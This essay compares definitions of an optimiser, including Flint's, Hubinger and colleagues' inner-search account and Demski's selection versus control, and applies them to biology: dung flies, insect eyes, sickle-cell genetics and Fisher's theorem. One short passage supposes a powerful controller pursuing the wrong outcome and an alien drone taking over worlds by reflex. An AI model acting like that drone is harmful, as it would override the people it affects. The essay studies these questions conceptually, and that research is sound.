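Altair suggests looking for the optimising part of a system by experiment. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, called glider guns, keep sending out small moving shapes. An experimenter could flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the shapes, and repeat this for every cell. The optimiser is where flipping a cell ruins the result. But Altair notes that flipping a cell far away might start a stray pattern that later crashes into the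 gun, even though nobody would call that empty patch of grid part of the gun.

### Bottle caps and livers

Filan's two counterexamples target definitions that compare an outcome with what would have happened otherwise. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. Suppose an open bottle left on a shelf for a month would still be full one time in eight. The capped bottle scores 3 bits against that baseline, but zero if the baseline includes the cap. Like the glue on the first coin, the cap removes outcomes from the feasible set but doesn't select among those that remain.

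Flint answers that the target and the basin are the same set. The capped bottle starts with its water inside and stays that way. If a molecule is put outside, nothing draws it back. Yudkowsky's account can also exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that includes a goal. Filan is uneasy about that reply, since it might also exclude programs that optimise badly in ways anyone could predict from their code.

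Flint's answer can make a museum guard look no different from a bottle cap. A guard who can stop thieves but can't recover a stolen painting also keeps things as they are, and if the states record only where the painting is, the target and the basin are again the same. The difference appears when the states include the thieves. The guard moves the museum from states with a thief in the gallery to states without one, whether the thief comes by the door or the window, while a cap does nothing to stop a hand unscrewing it. A commenter on Altair's draft similarly argues that the cap is not an optimiser because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change.

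The liver is a harder case because it is complicated and active. Compared with a baseline in which it is absent, the liver scores highly as an optimiser of its owner's bank balance. Altair's experiment would also identify it as an optimiser, since damaging it ruins the outcome.

Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He argues that asking which part of a system does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimising system that tends towards a high bank balance, and the liver is one of many parts the system needs.

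This goes too far, since Flint himself accepts that a robot can be separated from a vase. A more useful test is to disturb what a part supposedly optimises and see whether the part responds. If a thief empties the account, the owner may work overtime, but the liver carries on as before. If the owner's blood sugar falls, the liver releases more sugar. The liver is therefore a reasonable candidate for an optimiser of blood chemistry, but not of income, even though a high income depends on it.

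### Objections to Flint's account

Flint doesn't say how small the target set has to be. He excludes the universe's drift towards disorder because nearly all the universe's possible states are already disordered, which makes the target almost as large as the basin. A target with half the basin's states is smaller than the basin, but it would be strange to call a system an optimiser just for reaching it.

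Dividing the size of the basin by the size of the target would give a degree of optimisation instead of a yes-or-no answer. A ball that can start anywhere in a valley 100 metres wide and always stops within the same 10 centimetres has a ratio of 1,000, or about 10 bits. An instruction that sets a 64-bit memory cell to zero scores 64 bits, because the cell could have held any of 2⁶⁴ values, but few people would call the instruction a stronger optimiser than the ball.

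The choice of target is also too free. Billiard balls come to rest wherever they start and however someone pushes them, and states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of all states. The table therefore qualifies after all if the target is "all balls at rest". *A new definition of "optimizer"* (2021) lists other cases. Bread in an unattended toaster ends up toasted or burnt however it is placed, and a rocket burning its engines ends up without fuel. An animal starving in a place with no food ends up extremely thin whatever it weighed at first. It would therefore count as an optimiser for thinness, even while it searches desperately for food. A constraint, the lack of food, drives its weight down. If food appeared, the animal would eat it and move away from the supposed target.

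Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, a set of states that a system settles into. A review published with his essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance must, by definition, head for the target. Its main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a bubble expanding through space can do only one thing. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

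Some goals have no end state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, so there is no set of target speeds. Flint has the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit, and describes it as a continuous gradient. Altair handles such goals more simply by ranking the states. The person optimises by moving up the ranking, which need not have a top.

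Other systems find the best answer without starting from a guess and gradually improving it. In the comments on Flint's essay, John Wentworth described a program that takes a formula, works out its slope by algebra and solves for the point where the slope is zero. To minimise x² − 6x, it finds the slope, 2x − 6, and returns 3. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice. Even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers usually find by repeatedly improving an estimate. Wentworth answered that those repetitions solve a smaller problem within the original one, not the original problem itself.

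Another commenter tried to fit the program into Flint's definition by treating the memory that will hold the answer as the system. That memory can contain anything at the start and contains 3 at the end. Wentworth pointed out that this would make every program with an output an optimiser, and the commenter more or less agreed. A third suggestion was to call a system that finds the best state outright a "maximizer" and keep "optimizer" for systems that improve step by step. This would settle the argument by redefining the word, and anyone who calculates the best choice before acting would no longer count as an optimiser.

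Another problem with Flint's measure of robustness is that it combines two different abilities, surviving disturbances and getting round obstacles. A black hole at the centre of a galaxy would do very well on this measure. Matter that falls in doesn't come out, so the black hole grows from almost any starting arrangement of stars, and it would survive disturbances that would destroy any robot. But it does nothing to overcome obstacles. If a star is in a safe orbit, it stays there, and the black hole doesn't change its behaviour to bring the star closer.

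Finally, no closed system stays at its target for ever. The power runs out, and the builders, the house and the chamber eventually decay. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or claiming only that a system optimises up to some stated time.

### Looking inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally, guided by an explicitly represented objective, so their definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its effects. They note that a system can be optimised for a task without being an optimiser itself. The bottle cap's designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water in, so the designer was the optimiser. Similarly, training adjusts an image classifier until it makes few errors, but the finished classifier does not generally search for anything.

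The square-root program passes this test because its code contains a formula for the error and it tries successive guesses to reduce that error. Wentworth's algebraic program contains an objective but tries no alternatives, so on a strict reading it fails. The tree also fails. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as following rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance.

An advantage of this approach is that someone could, in principle, identify an optimiser before switching it on. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he wanted to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimiser, which is difficult without knowing what an optimiser looks like. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained neural networks contain such a search.

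The definition may exclude humans, who are among the most obvious optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues include them because, in their view, human brains run goal-directed optimisation algorithms. But it is far from clear that any part of a brain holds a person's objective the way the program's code holds its formula. When people weigh options against each other, they may not consult a stored scale of value.

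Evolution raises a similar problem. Variants arise in a population and those that reproduce persist, which resembles a search, but no part of the population contains a formula for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of an optimiser that produced other optimisers, but don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. Without the word "explicitly", the definition would include both humans and evolution, but we would then have to decide what counts as an implicit objective.

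They assume that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, one that its actions consistently serve, but say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that "optimiser" covers two kinds of process, and that Hubinger and colleagues define only one of them. A selection process can try any of its options, score each one and keep the best. His main example is simulated annealing, a computer method that generates candidate solutions one after another and gradually settles on good ones. A bad candidate wastes only the time taken to test it. Zoë is selecting if she writes out all 202 combinations of cinema tickets and nights out and then compares them.

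A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes which courses are still open to it, so it can't fly ten paths and keep the best. The bird at the berry bush is also a controller, because once it has stayed for nine minutes, it can't go back and leave after four.

Baselines are easier to set for selection than for control. In selection, an observer can inspect the options and their scores, and compare the chosen option with one picked at random. A controller's alternatives never happened, so an observer has to decide what else a missile, for example, might have done, and may also have to infer its goal.

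Demski considers several cases. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, and a more complicated version could do so without storing the target temperature in any one place. He compares plants to very complex thermostats. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula, without searching. A chess program is a controller that gets one chance at each game, but it searches a great many possibilities to choose each move.

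A system like the chess program can be good at selection but bad at control. For example, a satnav with an old map may select the shortest route on its map but fail to control the car's journey because the route leads to a closed bridge. Demski thinks people who confuse selection with control often confuse a model of the world with the world itself.

Demski could not find a sharp boundary between selection and control. Having perfect information about the options does not make a system a selector, because a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller. Control also does not require earlier choices to affect later ones. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed odds has the same options at every turn, yet Demski counts this as control because every bet wins or loses real money. Nor is selection limited to cases where only the final result matters, since organisms live and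 die throughout natural selection. He suggests that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two types of system, but says he is still somewhat confused.

### Changing the goal

*A new definition of "optimizer"* proposes retargetability as the test. A system is an optimiser if, for a wide variety of other goals, a short description of a change would turn it into something that scores unusually well on the new goal. The description must be much shorter than one of such a system from scratch. The square-root program passes because replacing one formula makes it solve another problem. A person passes because a change in what they care about would redirect all their skills. An evolving population passes because changing which traits lead to reproduction would redirect its evolution. A toaster fails because knowing how to toast bread is little help in designing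 something that makes paperclips.

An earlier version also required a system to score unusually well on its present goal. The revised version drops this requirement because someone who starts a war to improve the world is still pursuing a goal, even if the war makes the world much worse.

The essay identifies some weaknesses in this test. A designer could tangle a system's goal with its workings so that no short change would separate them, and the system would fail. A gigantic machine with a separate ready-made method for every conceivable goal would pass, because a short instruction could switch it from one method to another. The test also depends on judgements about what counts as "short" and "unusually well", which the essay does not define formally.

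The table applies each account to the same cases. Some verdicts come from the sources, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| System and supposed goal | Scores above a baseline | Moves to a target despite disturbances | Searches using an explicit objective | Short change gives it many other goals | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls: one chosen resting arrangement | No | No | No | No | Neither |
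| Satellite: its present orbit | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Bottle cap: water in the bottle | Yes, if the baseline has no cap | No | No | No | Neither |
| Liver: a high bank balance | Yes, if the baseline has no liver | Flint rejects the question | No | No | Neither |
| Ball in a valley: the bottom | Yes | Yes, weakly | No | No | Neither |
| Thermostat: a set temperature | Yes | Yes | No | No, only other temperatures | Control |
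| Tree: full size | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Control |
| Stepwise program: the square root of two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Algebraic program: the lowest value | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Arguably control |
| Person: a goal of their own | Yes | Yes, together with their surroundings | Disputed | Yes | Control, often with selection inside |

Only the stepwise program passes every test, which is unsurprising, since people wrote it to solve an optimisation problem. The accounts disagree most clearly about the tree and the thermostat. Both steer towards an outcome and correct for disturbances without comparing alternatives, so they fit the broad definition given at the start but not the narrow one that Hubinger and colleagues use.

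The narrow definition can exclude dangerous machines. Demski points out that a powerful controller might pursue the wrong outcome without searching for a plan. *A new definition of "optimizer"* gives a more extreme example, an alien drone that takes over worlds by reflex alone. The drone would fail the essay's own test for an optimiser but be just as dangerous, so the essay recommends looking for dangerous abilities directly, whether or not the system is an optimiser.

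## Do organisms and natural selection optimise?

Biologists who call living things optimisers may mean either that organisms do whatever best serves their reproduction, within the limits they face, or that natural selection searches among variants and keeps the best. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

Biologists usually use optimality models to argue that organisms optimise. In *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), John Maynard Smith explained that each model contains constraints, a quantity to maximise and an assumption about heredity.

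Maynard Smith pointed out that without constraints the best organism would live for ever, escape every predator and lay eggs at an infinite rate. A modeller therefore has to specify a phenotype set, the range of body forms or behaviours possible for the organism. The modeller also needs state equations, which describe the results of each form or behaviour, such as how fast an animal's fat reserves shrink while it looks for food.

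The quantity to maximise is ultimately fitness, a measure of expected reproductive success. Hardly anyone can measure how a small change in behaviour affects lifetime reproduction, so most models use a proxy, such as the foraging bird's berries per minute. The choice of proxy can be hard to defend. Human eyes can register single photons on a dark night, which presumably helps an animal to find food and mates, but the cells that detect them are among the most metabolically active in the body. Bialek says that nobody knows how to weigh this energy use against the benefit, so it is unclear what evolutionary theory predicts about night vision.

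The usual assumption is that offspring resemble their parents, so whichever type reproduces most becomes more common. But the outcome can also depend on which offspring inherit a gene, as the sex ratio shows. When females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce extra sons tend to have more grandchildren. The opposite is true when males outnumber females. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the population settles at equal numbers of each. This assumes that the genes affecting the sex ratio pass to sons and daughters alike. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only to sons, so it would spread by making its carriers father more sons, even when males already outnumbered females.

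### Dung flies

Yellow dung flies mate and lay eggs on and around fresh cowpats. The biologist Geoff Parker began timing their matings in the 1960s. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings, and a new male's sperm displaces it. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but the later he starts looking for another female.

Parker had no genetic markers for identifying which male had fathered which eggs, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60, as he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but those eggs didn't hatch. By interrupting matings at different times, he found that each extra minute of mating added fewer fertilised eggs for the male than the minute before. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay.

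In Maynard Smith's terms, the phenotype set is the range of possible copulation times, and the quantity to maximise is eggs fertilised per minute. The heredity assumption is that sons copulate for about as long as their fathers did. The problem has the same form as the bird's at the berry bush, with a female in place of the bush, so the marginal value theorem applies. A gain curve of roughly the right shape is

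F(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−0.06t))

where F is the share of a female's eggs that a male fertilises in t minutes. It rises towards a ceiling of 90%, closing about 6% of the remaining gap each minute, and reaches 80% after 36 minutes. The time T between copulations, which a male spends searching for females and guarding them, averages about 156 minutes. The theorem's rule, F′(t*) = F(t*)/(T + t*), then becomes

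0.06(156 + t*) = e^(0.06t*) − 1

At 30 minutes the left side is 11.2 and the right side 5.0, so the male gains by staying. At 60 minutes they are 13.0 and 35.6, so he has stayed too long. The two sides are equal at just under 43 minutes.

With the measured values, the model predicts that copulation lasts 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the flies' average as about 36. On the curve above, that six-minute difference lowers a male's fertilisation rate by less than 1%. Stopping at 20 minutes would lower it by about 15%, and carrying on for 80 would lower it by nearly 10%. The model therefore gives a good reason why flies don't copulate for 20 minutes, but only a very weak one why they should prefer 42 to 36.

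The simple version doesn't account for how a male's success depends on what other males do. Parker's group also calculated the copulation time that no male could improve on if all the others used it, and the prediction hardly changed.

Predicting differences between flies is a harder test of the model. Small males transfer sperm more slowly, and they take longer to find a mate because they lose fights over females. Both differences should make them copulate for longer. Cutting the 6% in the curve above to 4% raises the best copulation time from 43 minutes to 56. Small males do copulate for longer than large ones, as Simmons and colleagues report.

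The same measure explains why a male guards the female after mating. He stays on her back for about 16 minutes while she lays. A male who left straight after mating would save that time, but at average densities a searching male runs into a laying pair about once a minute, so another male would soon mate with her and displace his sperm. Parker calculated that guarding brings in more fertilised eggs per minute than leaving.

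### Insect eyes

An insect's compound eye consists of many small lenses packed over a curved surface, each supplying roughly one pixel of the image. If lenses of width d cover a head of radius R, each one takes in an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses divide the view into finer pixels. But light spreads out, or diffracts, as it passes through a small opening. This blurs each pixel over an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of the light, so the blur grows as the lenses shrink.

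If the two effects simply add, the total blur is

d/R + λ/d

Its slope with respect to d is 1/R − λ/d², which is zero when

d* = √(λR)

For green light, with a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres, and a head of radius 1 millimetre, the best lens is about 0.022 millimetres wide. Each effect then contributes a blur of about 1.3 degrees, two and a half times the width of the full moon. A lens half or twice as wide would increase the total blur by a quarter.

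An insect with a head four times as large should have lenses only twice as wide. The physiologist Horace Barlow checked this on specimens of many species in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does rise with the square root of head size. Bialek adds that the physicist Richard Feynman later made the same calculation for one species of bee and came within about 10% of the measured value.

The prediction has no adjustable numbers, so it is hard to dismiss as an explanation made up after the fact. However, it treats head size as given. A bigger head would always allow sharper vision, and the model does not explain why the insect doesn't have one.

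The model also assumes that image sharpness is what matters. In dim light, a wider lens collects more photons. During acrobatic flight, motion smears the image, so finer pixels would not help. Bialek therefore expects large, slow insects that fly in bright sunshine to have lenses closest to the predicted size, and says this is broadly correct.

### The spandrels dispute

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of explaining organisms in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that are always left over when a dome rests on four arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these leftover spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architects had made the spaces for them.

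Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of organisms arose as side effects of other changes. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground, but that doesn't explain why they were tiny. They could have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider ancestry, development and chance before assuming that a feature was the best one for some purpose.

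History can also determine which of several good designs a species has. Lewontin's *Adaptation* (Scientific American, 1978) warns that natural selection does not inevitably lead to adaptation. It gives the example of rhinoceroses, which have one horn in India and two in Africa. Horns are useful for defence, but there is no reason to think that one is better in India and two in Africa. The species may have reached different local optima from different starting points.

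Their most serious objection was that no observation could count against such explanations, because when a model fails, its defenders can always add a constraint or call the feature a compromise with some other need.

Dung fly research includes both a good and a doubtful case of repairing a failed model by changing its constraints. The early model assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs and pushed out the sperm already there. It predicted much longer copulations for the smallest males than anyone observed. Researchers then changed the constraint so that sperm first entered a separate chamber and the female's ducts moved it into storage. The new predictions matched observations for males of all sizes. Although the change was made to repair a failed model, tissue sections and radioactive labelling had independently shown that sperm takes this route.

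The doubtful case concerns virgins. A male can fertilise a virgin's eggs much faster because there is no rival sperm to displace, and the model puts the best copulation time with her at 11 minutes. Males take just as long with virgins as with other females. One could rescue the model by adding the constraint that males can't recognise virgins. But if the only evidence for that constraint is that males treat all females alike, the explanation is circular. An experiment on what males can detect would be more convincing. (The mistake costs them little, since only about 3% of the females arriving at cowpats are virgins.)

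Maynard Smith regarded the difficulty of testing as the most damaging of Lewontin's criticisms. He answered that an optimality model tests a particular set of assumptions about constraints, the quantity maximised and heredity, not whether nature optimises. When the prediction fails, at least one of those assumptions is wrong, and finding out which one teaches us something about the animal. This describes the sperm research well, but it leaves the general claim that organisms are optimal as a working assumption that no experiment can overturn.

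Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober tried to make adaptationism testable as a general claim in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994). They proposed judging one trait at a time. A model that includes natural selection but leaves out other evolutionary influences, such as chance, has to predict the trait with no statistically significant error. It also has to fit individuals, since a population's average can match the prediction even when most of its members don't. Adaptationism is broadly true if most traits pass this test, and false if few do.

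By this standard, the simplest dung fly model probably fails, because with enough flies a difference of six minutes would be statistically significant. But selection could hardly act on a difference that reduces a male's fertilisation rate by less than 1%. A fairer test would compare fertilisation rates as well as times, and by that test the flies would be very close to optimal.

Bialek also wants measurements, and complains that Gould and Lewontin's essay has no equations and almost no numbers. He thinks a claim that organisms maximise something is worth making only if the problem is hard, meaning that most possible designs would do badly at it. Spaces of many shapes would display mosaics well, but few would support a dome. In his view, the spandrels are therefore a good solution to the harder problem of holding up the dome. This concedes much of Gould and Lewontin's case, because a visitor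 who inferred the spandrels' purpose from the mosaics would be wrong.

### Optimal but variable

Variation between individuals is another reason to doubt that evolution optimises organisms. Two healthy animals of the same species can have very different amounts of a protein in the same type of cell, or very different strengths of connection between the same neurons. If evolution had tuned these quantities to their best values, one might expect them to be nearly the same across individuals.

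Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, argue that this expectation is mistaken. Suppose an organism's performance depends on two quantities, a and b, measured as distances from their best values, and that the shortfall from perfect performance is

100a² + b²/100

To keep the shortfall below 1, a must be within 0.1 of its best value, but b only has to be within 10 of its best value. Two organisms could therefore differ greatly in b and both be almost optimal. When performance depends on many quantities, it can be sensitive to some combinations of them and barely affected by others. Bauer and colleagues found this kind of variation near the optimum in five examples, from gene activity in fly embryos to artificial neural networks.

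One example was the human retina, where the light-sensitive cells lie in a disorderly pattern, unlike the neat rows in an insect's eye. The researchers calculated how much information 1,141 cells would gather from natural scenes if they lay in a regular lattice and if they were scattered at random. The lattice always gathered more, but only slightly, so a disorderly retina can be close to optimal.

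Compound eyes are different because each cell has its own lens. The spacing between cells sets the width of the lenses, so spacing the cells irregularly would make some lenses too narrow and others too wide. The theory correctly predicts order in compound eyes and disorder in the other kind of eye.

The result weakens both the argument from variability and the evidence for optimisation in the human retina. If cells scattered at random gather nearly as much information as any arrangement could, a retina can be nearly optimal without much selection on where the cells go. By Bialek's standard, placing the cells is an easy problem, so we learn little from the claim that evolution solved it well. The insect's lenses are better evidence because most other sizes would be noticeably worse.

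Even when the goal stays the same, constraints can largely determine which solutions are best. Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026), in *From the possible to the optimal*, used a computer to optimise networks of four genes that lay out the body plan of a simulated embryo. When the goal was for the genes' activity to indicate each cell's position as precisely as possible, the best networks produced a variety of patterns. The researchers then also required the pattern to stretch or shrink with the embryo, as it does in real flies, whose embryos vary in length by about 5%. With this constraint, the solutions converged on a few recurring designs that could not have been predicted from the goal alone.

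### Does selection maximise fitness?

The dung flies and the insect eyes suggest that selection can produce well-adapted organisms. But most specialists in population genetics, the mathematics of how gene frequencies change, disagree that selection itself maximises fitness, though ecology textbooks often say it does.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, traces some of the disagreement to the word "maximise". A claim that selection maximises fitness may concern a population's average fitness or each individual's traits, and it may describe either where evolution stops or the direction in which selection pushes. These two distinctions give four claims, and some can be true of a population when others are not.

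Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example of selection leaving many individuals in a population with less than the best available fitness. People inherit one copy of the gene involved from each parent. Someone with two ordinary copies is vulnerable to malaria, someone with one ordinary and one sickle copy is resistant, and someone with two sickle copies has severe anaemia. Suppose their relative fitnesses are 0.9, 1 and 0.2.

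If q is the proportion of sickle copies in the population and people mate at random, carriers of an ordinary copy have an average fitness of 0.9(1 − q) + q, and carriers of a sickle copy have an average fitness of (1 − q) + 0.2q. While sickle copies are rare, their carriers have the higher average fitness, so the copies spread. They stop spreading when the two averages are equal, at q = 1/9. At birth, 79.0% of people then have two ordinary copies, 1.2% have two sickle copies and 19.8% have one of each, which is the fittest genotype. At this equilibrium, these proportions stay the same from one generation to the next.

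Selection can't do better because people with one copy of each kind pass on only one of the two to each child. If every adult had the best genotype, mean fitness would be 1, but only half their children would have it. A quarter would have two ordinary copies and a quarter two sickle copies, so the mean would drop to 0.775. Selection would then raise the mean to 0.911 over the following generations, while the share of people with the best genotype fell from 50% to just under 20%.

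The population's mean fitness of 0.911 is the highest that any mixture of the two versions of the gene can sustain under random mating. The population is therefore optimal if we accept Mendelian inheritance as a constraint. Without that constraint it is not, because about four people in five have a worse genotype than the best available.

Perhaps the equilibrium is only temporary. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before it reaches the end of the line. If a mutation gave its carriers resistance to malaria without any risk of anaemia, it would spread, and eventually everyone could have the best trait. Birch accepts this reasoning but notes that it holds only if the right mutation arises and the environment stays the same for long enough.

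### Selection that lowers fitness

In the sickle-cell example, each genotype's fitness stays the same whatever the rest of the population is like. But when an organism's success depends on what others do, selection can make a whole population worse off.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, is a simple case. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their single parent did. If a proportion x of the population cooperates, then on average

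a cooperator has 3x offspring

a defector has 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x offspring

Defectors have more offspring than cooperators, whatever the fraction x of cooperators, so cooperation dies out. The mean number of offspring is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. If defectors start at 1% of the population, they are in the majority by the ninth generation. By the twelfth they make up more than 97%, and the mean has dropped to about 1.09. Selection alone lowers the mean in every generation.

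Yet each defector in the final population is doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator among defectors would have no offspring. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual would gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. Each organism's feasible set contains two behaviours, cooperating and defecting, and the others' behaviour is a constraint it can't alter.

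The table applies Birch's four claims to the two examples.

| Claim | Sickle-cell gene | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution stops only where mean fitness is highest | Yes, at 0.911, given random mating | No, it stops at 1, although 3 is possible |
| Selection raises mean fitness | Yes, given random mating | No, it lowers it every generation |
| Evolution stops only where every organism has the best feasible trait | No, about 80% do not | Yes, given what the others do |
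| Selection pushes the population towards that point | Not reliably, since it can make the best genotype rarer | Yes |

Even without such interactions, mean fitness can fall when two or more genes affect survival. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness decreases and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Sexual reproduction is largely responsible, because it breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. In a simple example, each organism has one copy of each of two genes. The first gene has versions A and a, and the second has versions B and b. Organisms with AB or ab have a fitness of 1, while those with Ab or aB have a fitness of 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If the organisms mate at random and the genes are shuffled freely, a quarter of the offspring are Ab or aB, and the mean falls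 to 0.875.

Biologists often picture selection as a climber on a landscape whose height is mean fitness, and treat local optima as the climber's main difficulty. These examples are a more serious problem for that picture, because they show that selection can lower mean fitness or stop before reaching even a local peak. In some models where fitness depends on what others do, a population settles at a fitness minimum and then splits into two diverging groups.

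### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher seemed to prove that mean fitness can't fall. His fundamental theorem of natural selection says that the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation between individuals that comes from the separate effects of their genes added together. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem appears to rule out the prisoner's dilemma, in which selection can lower mean fitness.

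It doesn't, because the theorem is about only part of the change. For organisms that copy themselves, the corresponding formula is

partial change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

When half the population defects, cooperators have 1.5 offspring and defectors 3. The mean is 2.25 and the variance 0.5625, so the formula gives an increase of 0.25. In the next generation, two-thirds of the population defects. If both types had as many offspring as before, the mean would be 2.5, exactly 0.25 higher. But with more defectors around, cooperators have only 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, so the mean actually falls to 1.89.

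George Price proposed in 1972 that Fisher had meant the partial change. On Price's reading, Fisher attributed this part to natural selection and the rest to a changing environment. This interpretation makes the theorem true for almost any population. Birch agrees that the mathematics is sound, but denies that the partial change is the part due to selection. In the example, selection increased the number of defectors, and the extra defectors reduced everyone's success, so it makes little sense to attribute the gain of 0.25 to selection and the loss to the environment.

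The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested, as a compromise, that the theorem gives the change due to selection acting in a constant environment. For this to work, the environment has to include the other genes in the population. Birch replies that in such cases selection can't act in a constant environment, because it changes how common genes are, for example by increasing the number of defectors.

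### Grafen's programme

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to defend the ecologists' way of thinking without relying on mean fitness. On this view, which he calls the "individual-as-maximizing-agent" analogy, biologists may treat an organism as if it were choosing the best available strategy. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he describes the question of when the analogy holds as central to Darwinism.

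Grafen starts from an equation that Price published in 1970. In its simplest form it is

Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here p is a number that each individual inherits, such as how many copies of a gene it has, and Δp is the change in the population's average p between generations. An individual's number of offspring is w, and the population average is w̄. Cov(w, p) measures how far individuals with a high p tend to have more offspring. In the population that is half defectors, let p be 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator. The covariance is then 0.375, and dividing it by w̄, which is 2.25, gives 0.167, the rise in the share of defectors from a half to two-thirds.

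Grafen then uses two terms to link this equation to an optimisation problem that each organism might be solving. There is scope for selection if individuals differ in fitness, and potential for positive selection if some feasible trait, perhaps one that no organism yet has, would spread if it appeared. He proves that there is neither scope nor potential if and only if every organism has the best feasible trait. If all organisms are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope. If some are further from it than others, gene frequencies change according to their covariance with fitness.

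The early proofs assume that organisms face the same problem and don't affect one another's fitness. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behaviour by replacing an organism's own fitness with inclusive fitness, which also includes its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. He still assumed that a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common the trait is, so the theory doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma above. The proofs also exclude mutation.

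Birch objects that a population can have neither scope nor potential and still be evolving, or have both and be at equilibrium. The sickle-cell population at q = 1/9 has stopped changing, but its members still differ in fitness, and a trait that gave malaria resistance without anaemia would spread. If everyone instead had one copy of each version of the gene, all would be equally fit and nobody could have a better trait, so there would be neither scope nor potential. The population would still change, because half the children would have a worse genotype. Grafen has himself drawn attention to such cases and admits that they may call the value of his links into question.

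The links also don't show that evolution is heading for an optimum. In populations that play a version of rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads by displacing one rival and then loses to another, in an endless cycle. The changes in gene frequency still satisfy Price's equation at every step.

Birch suggests working backwards from particular traits instead of searching for a universal law. Selection leads to the best feasible trait only under special conditions. If a trait is close to the best feasible one, those conditions probably held at least roughly while it evolved, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. For the dung flies, this would mean asking how males inherit their copulation times and whether cattle, cowpats and rival males have stayed much the same for long enough.

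### Organisms and selection as agents

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two habits that biologists often conflate. The first treats an evolved thing, usually an organism, as an agent with a goal, as when biologists ask what a dung fly gains by guarding a female. The second treats natural selection as the agent, choosing among variants as a breeder would. Comparisons of evolution with gradient descent usually follow the second habit. Economists who say that competition leaves only the most profitable firms can shift from one habit to the other.

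Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified, but has little sympathy for treating selection as one. The prisoner's dilemma supports him. A defector behaves like a sensible agent in a bad situation, but selection replaces cooperators with defectors, which a breeder who wanted a productive population would never choose to do. Selection also has no foresight. In the definition's terms, it consistently favours whatever reproduces most at the time, but that need not give the population as a whole a goal.

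Treating an organism as an agent requires its traits to contribute to one overall goal, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. Organisms usually meet this condition because the genes in a body depend on the same offspring to get into the next generation. It fails when a gene can spread at the others' expense. Male mice with one copy of a piece of chromosome called the t haplotype pass it to about 90% of their offspring, rather than the usual half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. The t haplotype spreads while harming the mice that carry it, so the mouse as a whole is not pursuing a single goal.

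## What do economists mean when they say people and firms optimise?

When economists say that a person optimises, they mean that she chooses the available option she ranks highest. When they say it of a firm, they usually mean that it makes as much profit as it can. Neither claim has to describe how anyone thinks, and economists disagree about why we should believe either.

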